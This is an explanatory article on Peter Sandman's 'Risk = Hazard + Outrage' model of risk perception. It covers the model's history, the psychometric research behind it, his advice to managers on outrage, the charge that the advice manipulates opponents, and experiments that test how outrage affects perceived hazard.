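# Risk = Hazard + Outrage: Peter Sandman's Model of Risk Perception

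## What the formula says and where it came from

"Risk = Hazard + Outrage" is a formula that Peter Sandman, an American specialist in risk communication, coined in the 1980s to explain why the dangers that frighten or anger the public are often not the ones that kill the most people. Risk communication means talking with people about threats to their health, safety or surroundings, sometimes to alarm them and sometimes to calm them. Sandman taught at Rutgers University in New Jersey and advised companies and government agencies, often on local disputes over pollution, such as an incinerator the neighbours did not want or a chemical in the tap water.

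### Two words for one word

Risk assessors measure a risk by multiplying how bad the harm would be by how likely it is. The result is often the expected number of deaths per year. In *Responding to Community Outrage*, Sandman (1993) calls this product "hazard" and uses "risk" to mean hazard plus "outrage". Outrage is everything else that affects how seriously people take a risk, including whether someone forced it on them, whether the burden falls fairly, whether they dread the illness, and whether they trust whoever is in charge.

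*Risk Communication* (Sandman, 1987) compares two dangers. One kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country. The other has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people at some point in the next decade. The expected toll of the second is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths over ten years, or 50 a year, so a risk assessor gives both the same score. Sandman expects the public to tolerate the scattered deaths but refuse to accept the threat to the neighbourhood, and he attributes the difference to outrage.

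Sandman (1994), in *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, treats such disagreements as disputes over the definition of "risk". He rejects four explanations that, like most, blame somebody: that the public is stupid, that it is ignorant but teachable, that activists and the media have stirred it up, and that the experts are mistaken or bought. In his account, experts define "risk" by the features they care about and call the public's concern with anything else "misperception". Each side considers only half of the concept, so the public underrates serious hazards that cause no outrage, and experts underrate small hazards that cause a great deal of it.

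People who teach the formula often miss this point. A training page from the Northwest Center for Public Health Practice (NWCPHP) gives it as "Hazard + Outrage = Perceived Risk", and *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997) describes it in much the same way. Adding "perceived" implies that hazard is the real risk and outrage distorts people's view of it, which is the reading Sandman wrote the formula to oppose.

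His redefinition does not settle how much outrage should count when an agency divides up its budget. Sandman grants that attention given to high-outrage, low-hazard risks is taken from deadlier ones, and that in this sense the public's priorities lead to deaths. Some kinds of outrage are also better justified than others. The American Industrial Hygiene Association's *Revisiting Sandman Outrage Model* (2024) sorts his twelve main outrage components into bias, values and trust. Memorability can lead to errors about hazard, because people tend to judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and so may overestimate the probability of a notorious accident. A complaint that a risk is unfair, by contrast, cannot be answered with death rates.

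The plus sign is shorthand. Sandman knew that technical readers found it imprecise, so he offered them R = f(H,O), meaning that risk is some function of hazard and outrage, and joked that this was "hazard plus outrage in their code". He gives no common unit for the two terms and no rule for combining them, so nobody can calculate R. Addition does suit his argument, though, because either term can make the total large by itself. Sandman holds that a risk with low hazard and high outrage is a big risk, but multiplying the two terms would put the result near zero if the hazard were tiny, however angry people were.

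Sandman acknowledges problems with both words. "Hazard" already had a technical meaning in the field. A cylinder of toxic gas, for example, is the hazard, and the chance and consequences of a leak are the risk. He liked "outrage" because it suggests a justified emotion, but it fits distrust and unfairness better than unfamiliarity, and it invites managers to dismiss the public as emotional. The word is also ambiguous, because when an agency misleads a town and the town reacts with fury, Sandman calls both the agency's conduct and the town's reaction "outrage". In ISHN's *Outrage versus moral panic*, he separates the two when measuring them, since asking how outrage-prone a situation is differs from asking people how outraged they are.

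### From a speech to a book

The idea began in 1985 as a speech called "Apathy Versus Hysteria". In it, Sandman used factors such as control, fairness and dread to separate the risks that people tend to underestimate from those they tend to overestimate. A booklet he wrote for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Explaining Environmental Risk* (1986), contained much of the thinking but not the later vocabulary. By 1987 he had decided that his audiences of industry and government managers cared about a slightly different distinction between what worries experts and what worries the public. He renamed the speech "Hazard Versus Outrage" and published a two-page version in the EPA's magazine that November.

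He then gave the talk perhaps 200 times in five years but put off publishing a full-length text, partly because the ideas kept changing and partly, he admits, because the speech paid well. A two-hour video followed in 1991, and its transcript became the core of the 1993 book. In the acknowledgments Sandman calls himself a "popularizer and integrator" of mostly other people's research. He omits footnotes because, he says, he could hardly trace each idea to its source, and this makes some of his factual claims hard to check.

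### The research he popularised

Much of that research was psychometric: psychologists had people rate many hazards on many scales, then looked for statistical patterns in the answers. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein led the early work in Oregon. For their 1979 paper *Rating the Risks*, volunteers ranked 30 activities and technologies from least to most risky. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others against it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. They also rated each item on nine characteristics, including how voluntary the risk is, how soon the harm appears, how well the people exposed understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

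The nine sets of ratings were strongly correlated. For instance, risks rated as voluntary also tended to be rated as well known and controllable. Factor analysis finds a few underlying dimensions that reproduce most of the correlations among the scales. Two dimensions were enough here, so each hazard could be plotted as a point on a two-dimensional map.

By the time of Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), a review in *Science*, the dimensions had settled into "dread" and "unknown". A hazard scores high on "dread" if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed, and if it provokes a gut reaction. It scores high on "unknown" if its effects are invisible, new, delayed and poorly understood.

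Handguns and food colouring sit in opposite corners of such a map. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) collected ratings on seven-point scales. Handguns got 4.4 for dread and 5.5 for the likelihood that a mishap is fatal, but only 1.8 for how little the people exposed know about the danger. Food colouring got 2.1, 2.6 and 5.0 on the same scales. In the 1970s, nuclear power was the outlier, at or near the bad end of every scale.

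Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, using the same 30 items. The original raters were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their spouses. For the new study, the researchers recruited 75 Americans online in 2013; 33 judged the risks and 42 the benefits. The order of the risks changed little, with a rank correlation of .83 between the two studies. Two factors again summarised the nine characteristics, but dread's share of the variance rose from 21 to 37 percent, while the unknown factor's share fell from 59 to 47 percent. Nuclear power dropped to tenth of the 30 items on the unknown scale. The samples are too small for a precise comparison, and group averages can make individuals look more consistent than they are.

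One result in the 2013 data fits poorly with Sandman's view that unfamiliar and unknowable risks are more outrageous. Dread raised judgments of risk, as he would expect, but a higher score on the unknown factor lowered them by about the same amount. The highest-ranked risks included smoking, firefighting and police work, whose dangers are well known.

### How far apart are harm and upset?

Sandman starts his argument by claiming that if you rank a long list of hazards by annual deaths, then again by how much each one upsets people, the two rankings will correlate at about .2. That means one ranking accounts for about 4 percent (.2 squared) of the variation in the other. He concludes that hazard and outrage are nearly independent.

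The book cites no study for the .2, and neither does the 1994 handout that repeats it. The nearest source is *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 EPA report, which Sandman cites to show that the match is no better for damage to ecosystems. The agency compared the problems it handled by their effects on health, ecosystems and human welfare, then compared the results with public concern. According to Bostrom, its experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 problems, while respondents to Roper polls from about the same time ranked chemical waste disposal and water pollution highest and indoor air pollution far lower. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), an interviewer talking to Lee Thomas, the agency's head, remarks that the two "do not correlate well" but gives no coefficient.

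The mismatch between polls and expert rankings was real, but it covered only environmental problems. Such a list leaves out high risks like motor vehicles and smoking, and low ones like home appliances. Correlations generally shrink when the things compared span a narrow range, so a low correlation for 31 kinds of pollution would not carry over to risks in general.

*Rating the Risks* used a much wider list of 30 items. It compared technical estimates of annual deaths, found for 25 of the items, with the average risk ratings from three lay groups and a group of experts.

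| Group | Correlation of risk ratings with annual deaths | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | .62 | 38% |
| Students | .50 | 25% |
| Active Club (a civic club) | .56 | 31% |
| Experts | .92 | 85% |

The experts largely equated risk with deaths. Lay people did not, but they still gave deaths considerable weight. Bostrom cites a 1981 study by Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues that found the probability of death to be a main factor in intuitive judgments of risk.

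Sandman has a possible reply, which is that judging a risk to be large and being upset by it are different things. The rating exercise leaned towards mortality. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who modelled their wording on the 1978 study, told people to consider "the risk of dying". Somebody can rate smoking as deadly and feel no indignation about it at all. Their results also suggest that a high rating need not come with a demand for action. Handguns had the highest risk score of all, yet the average rater wanted that risk cut hardly at all. Across the 30 items, perceived risk and the wish for more safety correlated at only about .2, where the 1978 study had found .66 to .75. (The resemblance to Sandman's figure is a coincidence: neither of these quantities is a death rate.)

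If we accept this reply, the .2 is only a guess about a quantity for which Sandman gives no data. The reply also fits poorly with his definition of risk. If outrage is part of what the public means by "risk", asking people how risky something is should pick up their outrage, and to some extent it does. In *Rating the Risks*, ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in a normal and a disastrous year, predicted the risk judgments of the League members and students almost perfectly.

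Those estimates also blur the line between the two terms. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official US reactor safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Slovic and colleagues thought this fear of disaster might explain the whole gap between nuclear power's low death toll and its high perceived risk. Sandman counts catastrophic potential as outrage, but a person who expects 100,000 deaths where the engineers expect 3,300 disagrees with them about hazard.

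These figures suggest that deaths account for between a quarter and two-fifths of the variation in lay judgments of risk. Outrage could explain much of the rest, but the figures do not support the claim that the public looks at outrage and ignores hazard.

### Broccoli, dioxin and the sniper

When people are outraged and also overestimate the hazard, better information will solve the problem if the overestimate is causing the outrage. If the outrage is causing the overestimate, information will do little until somebody deals with the outrage. Sandman believes the outrage is usually the cause, and he argues for this with a thought experiment.

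In Sandman's example, a calm audience listens to a scientist like Bruce Ames of the University of California, whose research suggested that natural carcinogens in food are far more dangerous than pesticide residues. After an hour, the speaker has convinced everyone that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. (Sandman says this oversimplifies Ames, and a footnote adds that broccoli also seems to prevent some cancers.) When another speaker asks which of the two the EPA should regulate, the audience still says dioxin. Sandman concludes that the audience's misperception of the hazard was never the problem, since correcting it did not change their policy preference.

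Most readers will probably agree about what the audience would say, though nobody in the story was asked. But that answer need not come from outrage. Broccoli is nourishing and dioxin is an unwanted contaminant, so someone who felt no outrage and only weighed harms against benefits would also choose to regulate the dioxin. The example does show that people's policy preferences don't always follow their beliefs about hazard. It doesn't show whether outrage inflates estimates of hazard, because this audience is calm and accepts the correction. Testing that requires varying the outrage and seeing whether the estimates change with it, and Sandman's *Hazard Versus Outrage* (1995) prints the broccoli story next to an experiment of that kind.

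Sandman says outrage counts for more than hazard except when the hazard is huge. If he tells you that a sniper has a 1 in 3 chance of getting you today, your response will not depend on outrage. If the chance is 1 in 3,000, or even 1 in 300,000, Sandman thinks outrage will decide whether you take the threat seriously. The formula allows for this exception because it adds the two terms, so differences in outrage hardly change the total when the hazard is large enough.

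Sandman offers no evidence for where the changeover happens, and his two nearest examples differ by a factor of a thousand. "Huge" must also mean something narrower than his definition of hazard implies. Smoking is an enormous hazard by expected deaths, yet he lists it among the dangers that it is hard to make people worry about. The threat from the sniper is different because it is personal, likely and immediate.

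## How to diagnose outrage and reduce it

Sandman wrote his 1993 book for managers facing people who are very upset about something the managers consider a small hazard. Before using its advice, a manager has to check that this really is the situation. The manager then has to find out what is causing the outrage and deal with it, which usually means changing how the organisation behaves and admitting things it would rather not mention.

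### Step one: choose the task

Start by estimating hazard and outrage separately. Sandman uses the two estimates to choose among four tasks:

| Hazard | Outrage | Task | Message in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Precaution advocacy | "Watch out!" |
| Low | High | Outrage management | "Calm down." |
| High | High | Crisis communication | "We'll get through this together." |
| Medium | Medium | Public participation, or "the sweet spot" | "And what do you think?" |

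"Public participation" and "the sweet spot" are two names for the same case, which Sandman (2003) called "stakeholder relations" in *Four Kinds of Risk Communication*. He explained there that he had taught only precaution advocacy and outrage management until the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which he decided that a serious hazard with high outrage needed its own skills.

The tasks differ in audience and method. Apathetic people will listen for only a few seconds, so precaution advocacy relies on short messages in the mass media. The communicator has little need to listen, because the audience has few objections. Outrage management happens face to face, and the audience does most of the talking. A few committed opponents lead the fight while a larger, less angry group watches, and the dispute ends when the leaders declare victory or the watchers think they have won enough. In a crisis,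 nearly everyone is following the news, and people are more frightened and miserable than angry. The communicator should avoid over-reassuring them, admit uncertainty and give them things to do. The audience really wants the technical details only in the sweet spot.

Communicators can easily pick the wrong task. In *Precaution Advocacy*, Sandman recalls that officials expected panic when they began warning people about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. He and his Rutgers colleague Neil Weinstein told them to expect apathy, and New Jersey did have trouble persuading people to spend $20 on a test. One site can also need two tasks at once. Factory workers may be so used to a chemical that they stop taking precautions, while neighbours who don't know what is coming out of the chimney are alarmed.

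Sandman suggests that managers measure outrage with surveys and focus groups, or just by asking their spouse, their secretary and someone who works in the cafeteria. People who don't complain may still be worried. He thinks the best sign of outrage is that people exaggerate the hazard, because most people are apathetic about most risks. But this sign is only reliable if the manager's own estimate of the hazard is right. If the company has underestimated the danger, neighbours who judge it correctly will seem to be exaggerating and so look outraged.

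Sandman leaves the hazard estimate to others, since he has no training in risk assessment and believes experts are right about hazard more often than the public is. In practice, the estimate often comes from the client, who would prefer a low one. Sandman describes a company that received draft risk assessments of its Californian plants from the regional agencies and looked for mistakes only in those high enough to require a warning to the neighbours. The mistakes it found may have been real, but if the agencies had erred in both directions, correcting only the overestimates turned random error into bias. Sandman told the company this was dishonest, and had considerable difficulty convincing it.

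Managers should also check their own feelings. Sandman (1995) writes in *The Nature of Outrage* that managers who face outraged people are almost certainly outraged at them in return, and may mistake their own anger for strategy. One food company sent him a draft brochure on pesticide residues that made worried people look foolish, although it was meant for the company's own worried customers.

### Step two: find the sources of outrage

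*Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman, 1991) lists each component as a pair of opposites, such as "voluntary" and "coerced". The table below gives the opposite that raises outrage in each pair and the response Sandman recommends in the 1993 book.

| Component | What it means | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Coerced | Someone else chose the risk for people, or hid it from them | Ask permission, or at least offer more choice |
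| Industrial | A company or agency causes the risk, rather than nature | Don't compare it with natural risks |
| Exotic | People have no experience of the risk or the technology | Explain it, bad news included; offer tours and demonstrations |
| Memorable | People can easily picture something going wrong | Bring up the notorious accident yourself, repeatedly |
| Dreaded | The harm or its source horrifies or disgusts people, as cancer, radiation and waste do | Treat the feeling as legitimate |
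| Catastrophic | Many people could die at once | Take the worst case seriously and make it smaller, as well as less likely |
| Unknowable | The science is uncertain, experts disagree, or people cannot detect their exposure | Admit the uncertainty, include critics' estimates in the range, and let people monitor the risk |
| Controlled by others | Someone else carries out the risky activity | "Share the knife" through advisory boards, outside audits and negotiation |
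| Unfair | The people who bear the risk don't get the benefits | Negotiate compensation |
| Morally relevant | People think the harm is wrong, whatever its size | Accept zero as the goal, even if you can't reach it |
| Untrustworthy source | People doubt whoever is in charge | Stop asking for trust and let critics check |
| Unresponsive process | The organisation is secretive, unapologetic, rude, cold or out of step with local values | Disclose, apologise, be courteous and compassionate, and respect local values |

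The twelve components are a checklist rather than a scoring system. Sandman concedes that researchers have no equation for weighting them. He mentions eight more, including harm to children and to future generations, but thinks these twelve dominate most disputes.

Chauncey Starr, who studied risk for the power industry, gave the example of carving a roast. When you carve, you hold the meat with your fingers quite close to the blade. If somebody else takes the knife, you pull your hand back, even if you like and trust that person. In a dispute over a factory, the company controls the risk, like the person holding the knife, and keeps telling the neighbours that they are safe.

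A Japanese incinerator shows how a company can make a risk easier to detect. Incinerators have to run hot enough to burn the waste completely, and the neighbours couldn't tell whether this one did. The operators settled the dispute by putting a seven-foot neon sign on the roof and connecting it to the temperature gauge. Sandman believes the sign also lowered the hazard, because engineers are less likely to let the temperature drift when the whole town can see it.

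Other remedies only require officials to change what they say. When used syringes washed up on New Jersey beaches in the late 1980s, state officials insisted that they were not hazardous, and the public stayed upset. Rhode Island's health commissioner agreed that the health risk was essentially zero, but called the waste disgusting and promised to do whatever it took to stop it. According to Sandman, people there responded by asking how much he planned to spend.

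If a company offers, unprompted, to build a park as compensation, residents will see a bribe and wonder how bad the pollution must be. The same park causes less outrage if the residents ask for it in a negotiation. The company may then feel blackmailed, which Sandman considers a good sign because it suggests the two sides have more equal power.

Sandman recommends accountability as the remedy for distrust. A company about to test its site for groundwater contamination can ask its critics to help design the test, and can agree with them beforehand which results would count as serious, debatable or clean. If it says house prices won't fall, it can sign a contract to cover any loss.

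### Step three: acknowledge the bad news

Sandman considers acknowledgment the essence of risk communication. It means saying openly that the risk is frightening, that you have handled it badly, or that you can't completely fix it.

Sandman uses a seesaw to explain how this works. Suppose a neighbourhood is worried about the electromagnetic fields around a power line. The evidence of harm is uncertain and the line was there before the houses, but some studies find health effects and nobody warned the buyers. If the utility keeps repeating the reassuring points, the neighbours will keep repeating the alarming ones. If the utility instead says that conflicting studies are frightening, and that many people would expect it to have known about the risk, the neighbours no longer have to insist on these points. They may even reply that the utility couldn't have known. Parents do the same when they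 tell a child that the medicine tastes awful.

Reducing outrage doesn't require agreeing with false claims. Sandman tells companies not to "admit" that a small hazard is huge. But he thinks they have less room to exaggerate than their opponents do. Sandman (2006) holds that misleading people works when you want to arouse outrage and backfires when you want to reduce it. In the 1993 book he compares activists to smoke detectors, which people forgive for a false alarm but not for missing a fire. He expects "extremely dangerous" to beat "absolutely safe" in any public argument, but thinks "a little dangerous" has a better chance against it.

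Organizations should also disclose bad news early. Sandman's rule is that you can safely keep a secret only if you would bet that nobody will find out, or that people won't mind if they do.

Suppose a factory that must report its toxic emissions every year announces "Emissions down 27 percent!" and leaves people to find the remaining 54 tons in the report. The headline is true, but the news story will probably lead with the 54 tons anyway, and the company will look as if it had hoped nobody would notice. If the company instead opened with the 54 tons, said that this was still too much, and then mentioned the cut, readers would learn the same facts and also see that it cares about the remaining emissions.

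Sandman advises estimating risk on the high side while the facts are still coming in. His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where he was present. In his account, the state health department assumed that radioactive iodine would escape, settle on the grass and get into cows' milk, so it told people not to drink local milk. It tested the milk several times over the next few weeks. Each time, it announced that it had found no iodine but that people might still want to be careful, because the iodine might be taking longer than expected to pass through a cow or the test might not be sensitive enough. When the department finally said the milk was safe, sales recovered fully.

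Metropolitan Edison, the utility, first said that everything was under control and that no radiation was escaping beyond the plant. For the next few days it had to keep announcing that things were a little worse than it had thought. Sandman says that by the time the news improved, nobody believed the company.

He gives no sales figures or polls, and the comparison is not a clean test of his advice, because the department and the utility were reporting on different things and people may have trusted a health agency more than the reactor's owner from the start. Still, an organisation would understandably lose credibility if each new statement were worse than the last.

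Estimating a risk too high can also do harm. The farmers lost sales even though the department never found any iodine in their milk, and a false alarm about groundwater can lower house prices. A warning can also be hard to take back. DuPont paid about $500 million for crop damage that growers blamed on its fungicide Benlate. When it then announced that further research had cleared the product, critics accused it of walking away from its responsibilities. Sandman therefore tells companies to give the most likely case along with the worst one, and to decide how they will judge test results before they test.

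Acknowledgment is hardest when people don't know the bad news and may never find out. One of Sandman's clients wanted to sell a product containing a few parts per trillion of a notorious toxic chemical, a lower concentration than in milk. The company drafted an announcement and tested it on focus groups, who respected its honesty but said they would never use the product. It then planned to ask focus groups how they would react if activists discovered the chemical after the launch. The company shelved the product for other reasons. Sandman concedes that some secrets are impossible to reveal, so his case for candour is strongest when the secret is likely to come out anyway.

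### When the neighbours are right

An electric company complained to Sandman that people living near the site of a proposed power plant "perceive" the risks to them as greater than the benefits. He concluded that the residents were right. The risks to their health, surroundings and finances were modest, but they would get almost nothing in return, so even calm residents would have had good reason to say no. If the company won't give up the plant, it can improve its offer until the residents have a reason to accept, or it can force the plant on them.

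Sandman would have the company negotiate before resorting to force. It should say frankly that the state will probably approve the plant with or without the residents' support, but that their support is still worth something. *Managing Justified Outrage* (Sandman, 2008) recommends being candid about power in this way and admitting that the opponents are right. Sandman says that calming opponents makes them readier to negotiate and "more realistic in defeat or more generous in victory", though it doesn't end their opposition and shouldn't.

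Reducing outrage may put residents at a disadvantage, though. In the 1993 book, Sandman says that a community is most likely to stop a project when it believes it will lose, because it then feels the most outrage, recruits the most volunteers and uses the most extreme tactics. If he is right, a company that calms residents whose objection is sound also makes them less likely to win.

### The charge of manipulation

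In *Advice on Making Nice*, Burton (1999) accuses Sandman of helping companies divide their opponents. Burton argues that companies use Sandman's approach to win over moderate groups and isolate radicals. The article appeared in PR Watch, a newsletter critical of the public relations industry.

One of Sandman's examples is Camisea, a gas project that Shell planned in the Peruvian rainforest. Shell invited some 90 interested groups to workshops in Lima, Washington and London to discuss how the project should go ahead, but not whether it should. The groups disagreed about whether to take part. Shell later pulled out, citing the economics and disagreements with the Peruvian government. Sandman recalled with approval that some of the groups had lobbied the government on Shell's behalf because they feared that another company would do the job worse.

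Parts of Burton's case rest on a misreading. He takes the "risk" in the formula to mean risk to the company, but Sandman told Kendall (2004), a former student who interviewed him, that he didn't mean this. Burton also infers that companies should attend to how people see them and not to real hazards. But Sandman says in the 1993 book that companies have a moral, legal and political obligation to reduce the hazard as far as is feasible, and that communication used as a substitute is "doomed to fail, and rightly so".

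The book supports Burton, however, on dividing opponents. Sandman advises companies to invite hostile activists to collaborate, partly because those who refuse risk looking unreasonable and losing their influence. He also says that "erstwhile troublemakers" who join an industry's advisory panel soon sound "a lot like industry apologists". He calls this outrage reduction and denies that it is co-optation.

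Sandman's better defence is that he asks companies to give up real control. In 1995 Shell wanted to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil platform, and Greenpeace led protests against dumping it at sea. Burton reports that Sandman advised Shell to set aside the full cost of disposal on land and let environmental groups decide whether to spend all of it on the platform or some of it on other environmental work. Shell refused. Burton thinks the offer might have split the environmental movement, but it would also have given Shell's critics the money and the decision.

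Sandman also points out that he works for both sides. He began by helping environmental groups arouse concern about pollution, and he told Kendall that he tries to get both sides to listen better, whoever hires him. That is relevant to his motives, but his help still isn't equally available to both sides. Burton put his fee at $650 to $1,200 an hour, which a company can afford much more easily than a neighbourhood group.

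In the 1993 book, Sandman also addresses the worry that outrage reduction might work too well. He agrees that outrage is the best way to force companies to reduce hazards, and credits it with most of the environmental progress of the previous 25 years. But he replies that small hazards take attention away from deadlier ones, and that a serious hazard can still get action without much outrage. For example, a consensus formed quickly against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although the public was fairly calm about them. He concedes that while people can deal with radon in their own homes, reducing factory emissions takes collective action, which often depends on public pressure and therefore usually on outrage.

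Sandman's defence answers only part of the charge. It works best when the hazard really is small, but he leaves that judgment to experts who often work for the client. A company can use the same steps to calm people about a hazard it has underestimated or is hiding. The neighbours' protection then depends on how much control they have gained. If they helped design the groundwater test, they have a good chance of discovering the contamination, but if they received only an apology and a sympathetic hearing, they may stop looking for it.

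## How well the model holds up in experiments

Sandman and various colleagues ran four experiments to test whether outrage makes people overestimate a hazard, a question the broccoli story left open. They used invented news stories with different levels of outrage. Outrage usually made people feel more threatened, but the size of the effect varied widely. In the last experiment, clear data from a trusted scientist reassured angry readers as much as calm ones.

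### Three experiments with invented news

Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, report three experiments on adults in suburban New Jersey. Each person read about a local danger and the state agency handling it, then rated the risk. In the low-outrage versions the agency's spokesman was open and respectful, and in the high-outrage versions he was secretive or dismissive. These were the average ratings:

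| Experiment | Readers | Scale | Low outrage | High outrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, leaking barrels | 86 | 1–6 | 4.18 | 4.59 |
| Study One, planned incinerator | 86 | 1–6 | 3.19 | 3.44 |
| Study Two, leaking barrels | 156 | 1–6 | 2.65 | 4.96 |
| Study Three, chemical spill | 499 | 3–18 | 13.42 | 14.18 |

In Study One, people read the stories at home and could look back at them while answering. Of those who read the barrels story with the secretive spokesman, 85 percent said they would feel angry, compared with 43 percent of the story's other readers. But neither story produced a statistically significant difference (one unlikely to be due to chance alone) in how serious people thought the risk was.

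For Study Two, the researchers exaggerated the contrast and took the story away before asking questions, so participants couldn't reread it. The bad spokesman now refused to name the chemicals because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the residents were furious. The good one handed out a list of the chemicals at a friendly meeting. The seriousness rating nearly doubled, but the researchers had changed the spokesman, the neighbours and the rereading rule together, so they couldn't tell which change mattered most. The researchers later called this portrayal of the agency "arguably unrealistic".

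They also describe the technical information in the two versions as identical, which is not quite right. In the calm version, residents learn what is in the barrels, but in the other, the exact contents are "still unknown". A reader could reasonably think that barrels of unknown chemicals are more dangerous.

Study Three was larger and used a more believable scenario. Lightning ruptures a tank and spills perchloroethylene, a cleaning solvent suspected of causing cancer, onto nearby lawns. In the low-outrage version, the official promises to test wells and reconsider the safety rules, and the nearest neighbour is "impressed". In the high-outrage version, the official calls the accident a fluke and tells people to arrange their own tests, and the neighbour is "furious". Readers rated how serious the risk was, how important it was and how worried they would be, and the researchers added up the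 three ratings.

Outrage raised this index by 0.76 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect by the usual convention. It did not significantly affect whether people would spend $500 on a water test. Even with the helpful official, people's average answer was between "serious" and "very serious", although the cancer risk in the story was tiny.

High-outrage readers also rated the story as containing less technical detail. Adding several paragraphs of technical detail did not change that rating or the perceived risk. People who dislike how an agency behaves may feel uninformed no matter how much it tells them.

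### Outrage against a spill 100,000 times worse

Another group in Study Three read about the helpful official dealing with a much worse spill. The researchers multiplied the differences in toxicity, exposure and number of people exposed, and estimated that the hazard was about 100,000 times that of the small spill. The index did not change significantly.

Sandman made this the centrepiece of his 1995 handout, where he writes that outrage affected perceived seriousness "more than five orders of magnitude of actual seriousness". He gives no effect size. He also says that readers answered a question about buying a house in the spill area, but the questionnaire reprinted in *Testing the Role of Technical Information in Public Risk Perception* (Johnson, Sandman and Miller, 1992) contains no such question.

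In the journal article, Sandman and colleagues are more cautious, calling the effect of outrage across the three experiments "significant but not overwhelming". In Study Three, outrage accounted for just under 1 percent of the variation in perceived risk. Readers' general intolerance of pollution, measured with statements such as "The public has the right to demand zero pollution from industry", accounted for about 7 percent. The 1 percent figure isn't comparable with Sandman's estimate, which he emphasizes, that actual harm explains only 4 percent of public concern. His estimate concerns differences between hazards, while the 1 percent concerns differences between readers of stories about the same spill.

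Even a small effect of outrage could matter more than hazard if hazard had almost no effect, but Study Three was poorly designed to detect an effect of hazard. It compared only about 96 people who read about the worse spill with about 127 others, whereas the test of outrage used all 499 readers of the small-spill stories. With groups as small as 96 and 127, an effect as large as that of outrage would not have reached statistical significance. When asked simply how serious the situation was, people did rate the worse spill higher, by a little under a third of a standard deviation.

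The figure of 100,000 also overstates the difference in risk for any one resident. (The researchers' own reports differ on this figure. Johnson and colleagues put it at about 80,000, while Johnson and Sandman (1992), in *Outrage and Technical Detail*, put it at 800,000.) In the printed stories, the cancer risk from drinking water at the legal limit rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the contamination of the puddles rises from 5 to 100 parts per billion. Together, these increases make the risk to one person about 2,000 times as great (100 × 20). Much of the remaining difference comes from the number of homes affected, which need not change how worried a resident of one of them would be.

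Even a 2,000-fold difference is a lot for readers to ignore. But the official in both stories says he doesn't expect any well to be seriously contaminated. Each person also read only one story, with nothing to show whether one in 10,000 was high.

In his introduction to the web copy of *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman says that his belief in the greater influence of outrage rests on two decades of consulting and "a scant handful of empirical research studies", most of which are in that article.

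### Showing angry people the data

*Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998) reports a larger experiment in which some readers did get help interpreting the numbers. The researchers mailed stories and a questionnaire to homeowners in North and South Carolina, and 1,402 responded. Each imagined living in a house where tests had found radiation. In the high-outrage story, the radiation came from sand that had once covered spent nuclear fuel and that somebody had illegally used in the foundations. In the matching low-outrage story, the sand contained natural uranium.

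Both groups learned that their lifetime risk of lung cancer from the radiation was 1 in 100,000. Some also received a chart showing a ladder of radiation levels, with a red arrow at their own level near the bottom. The chart gave the cancer risk at each step, compared it with the risk of dying from other diseases, and marked the level at which the EPA recommends action. The researchers then combined the answers to four questions about danger, the chance of cancer, concern and fear into a threat score from 4 to 23.

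| | Risk figure only | Risk figure and chart |
|---|---|---|
| High outrage | 12.57 | 10.45 |
| Low outrage | 9.76 | 7.63 |

When participants received only the risk figure, outrage added 2.8 points. The published test statistics imply an effect of roughly 0.7 of a standard deviation, nearly three times the effect in Study Three. This is the best experimental evidence for Sandman's model. Another group read about natural radon with a cancer risk of 40 in 1,000, which was 4,000 times the risk given to people who read about illegal nuclear waste under their floors. When they received only the figure, the radon group was no more willing to pay for repairs or move house than the nuclear waste group.

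The chart lowered the threat score by just over two points in both groups. This counts against Sandman's claim in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* (1991) that "outraged people don't pay much attention to hazard data." High-outrage readers did pay little attention to bare probabilities, since those given a risk of 1 in a million felt about as threatened as those given 1 in 100,000, but the chart let them see that their own level was low.

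Other high-outrage readers were told only that the radiation was 200 times less than the normal outdoor level. This lowered their threat score by 1.6 points, although they were not told the chance of cancer. The same kind of comparison could mislead people about a substance that is dangerous even at normal levels.

Even with the chart, high-outrage readers felt more threatened than low-outrage readers who had only the number. The chart's success may have depended on who supplied the data. The test results came from a fictional university scientist, Dr Susan Baxter, whom both groups trusted about equally, even though high-outrage readers distrusted the state's spokesman. The experiment doesn't show that the chart would have worked if the spokesman had handed it out. The result does support Sandman's advice to let outsiders check the facts.

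### What else the stories changed

The trusted scientist in the 1998 study also helps address a problem with the 1993 experiments. Readers who thought the spokesman was hiding something had good reason to doubt his claim that the barrels were harmless, so their higher risk ratings may have reflected disbelief rather than anger. Sandman and colleagues recognised this and suggested a study with a neutral source. The 1998 study used one, and outrage still raised the threat score, so disbelief of the official in charge can't be the whole explanation.

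But some of the stories changed the hazard along with the outrage. In the spill story, the unhelpful official won't test wells, check neighbours for symptoms or recommend dikes around the tanks. His town's residents are less safe as a result, because nobody will notice if the solvent reaches their water, and the next leak will spread just as easily. A reader who rates the risk higher for that reason is judging the hazard correctly. Sandman could answer that real disputes work the same way, since an agency that ignores people often protects them badly too. That is a good reason to want responsive agencies, but changing both hazard and outrage makes the experiment a weaker test of whether outrage distorts judgment.

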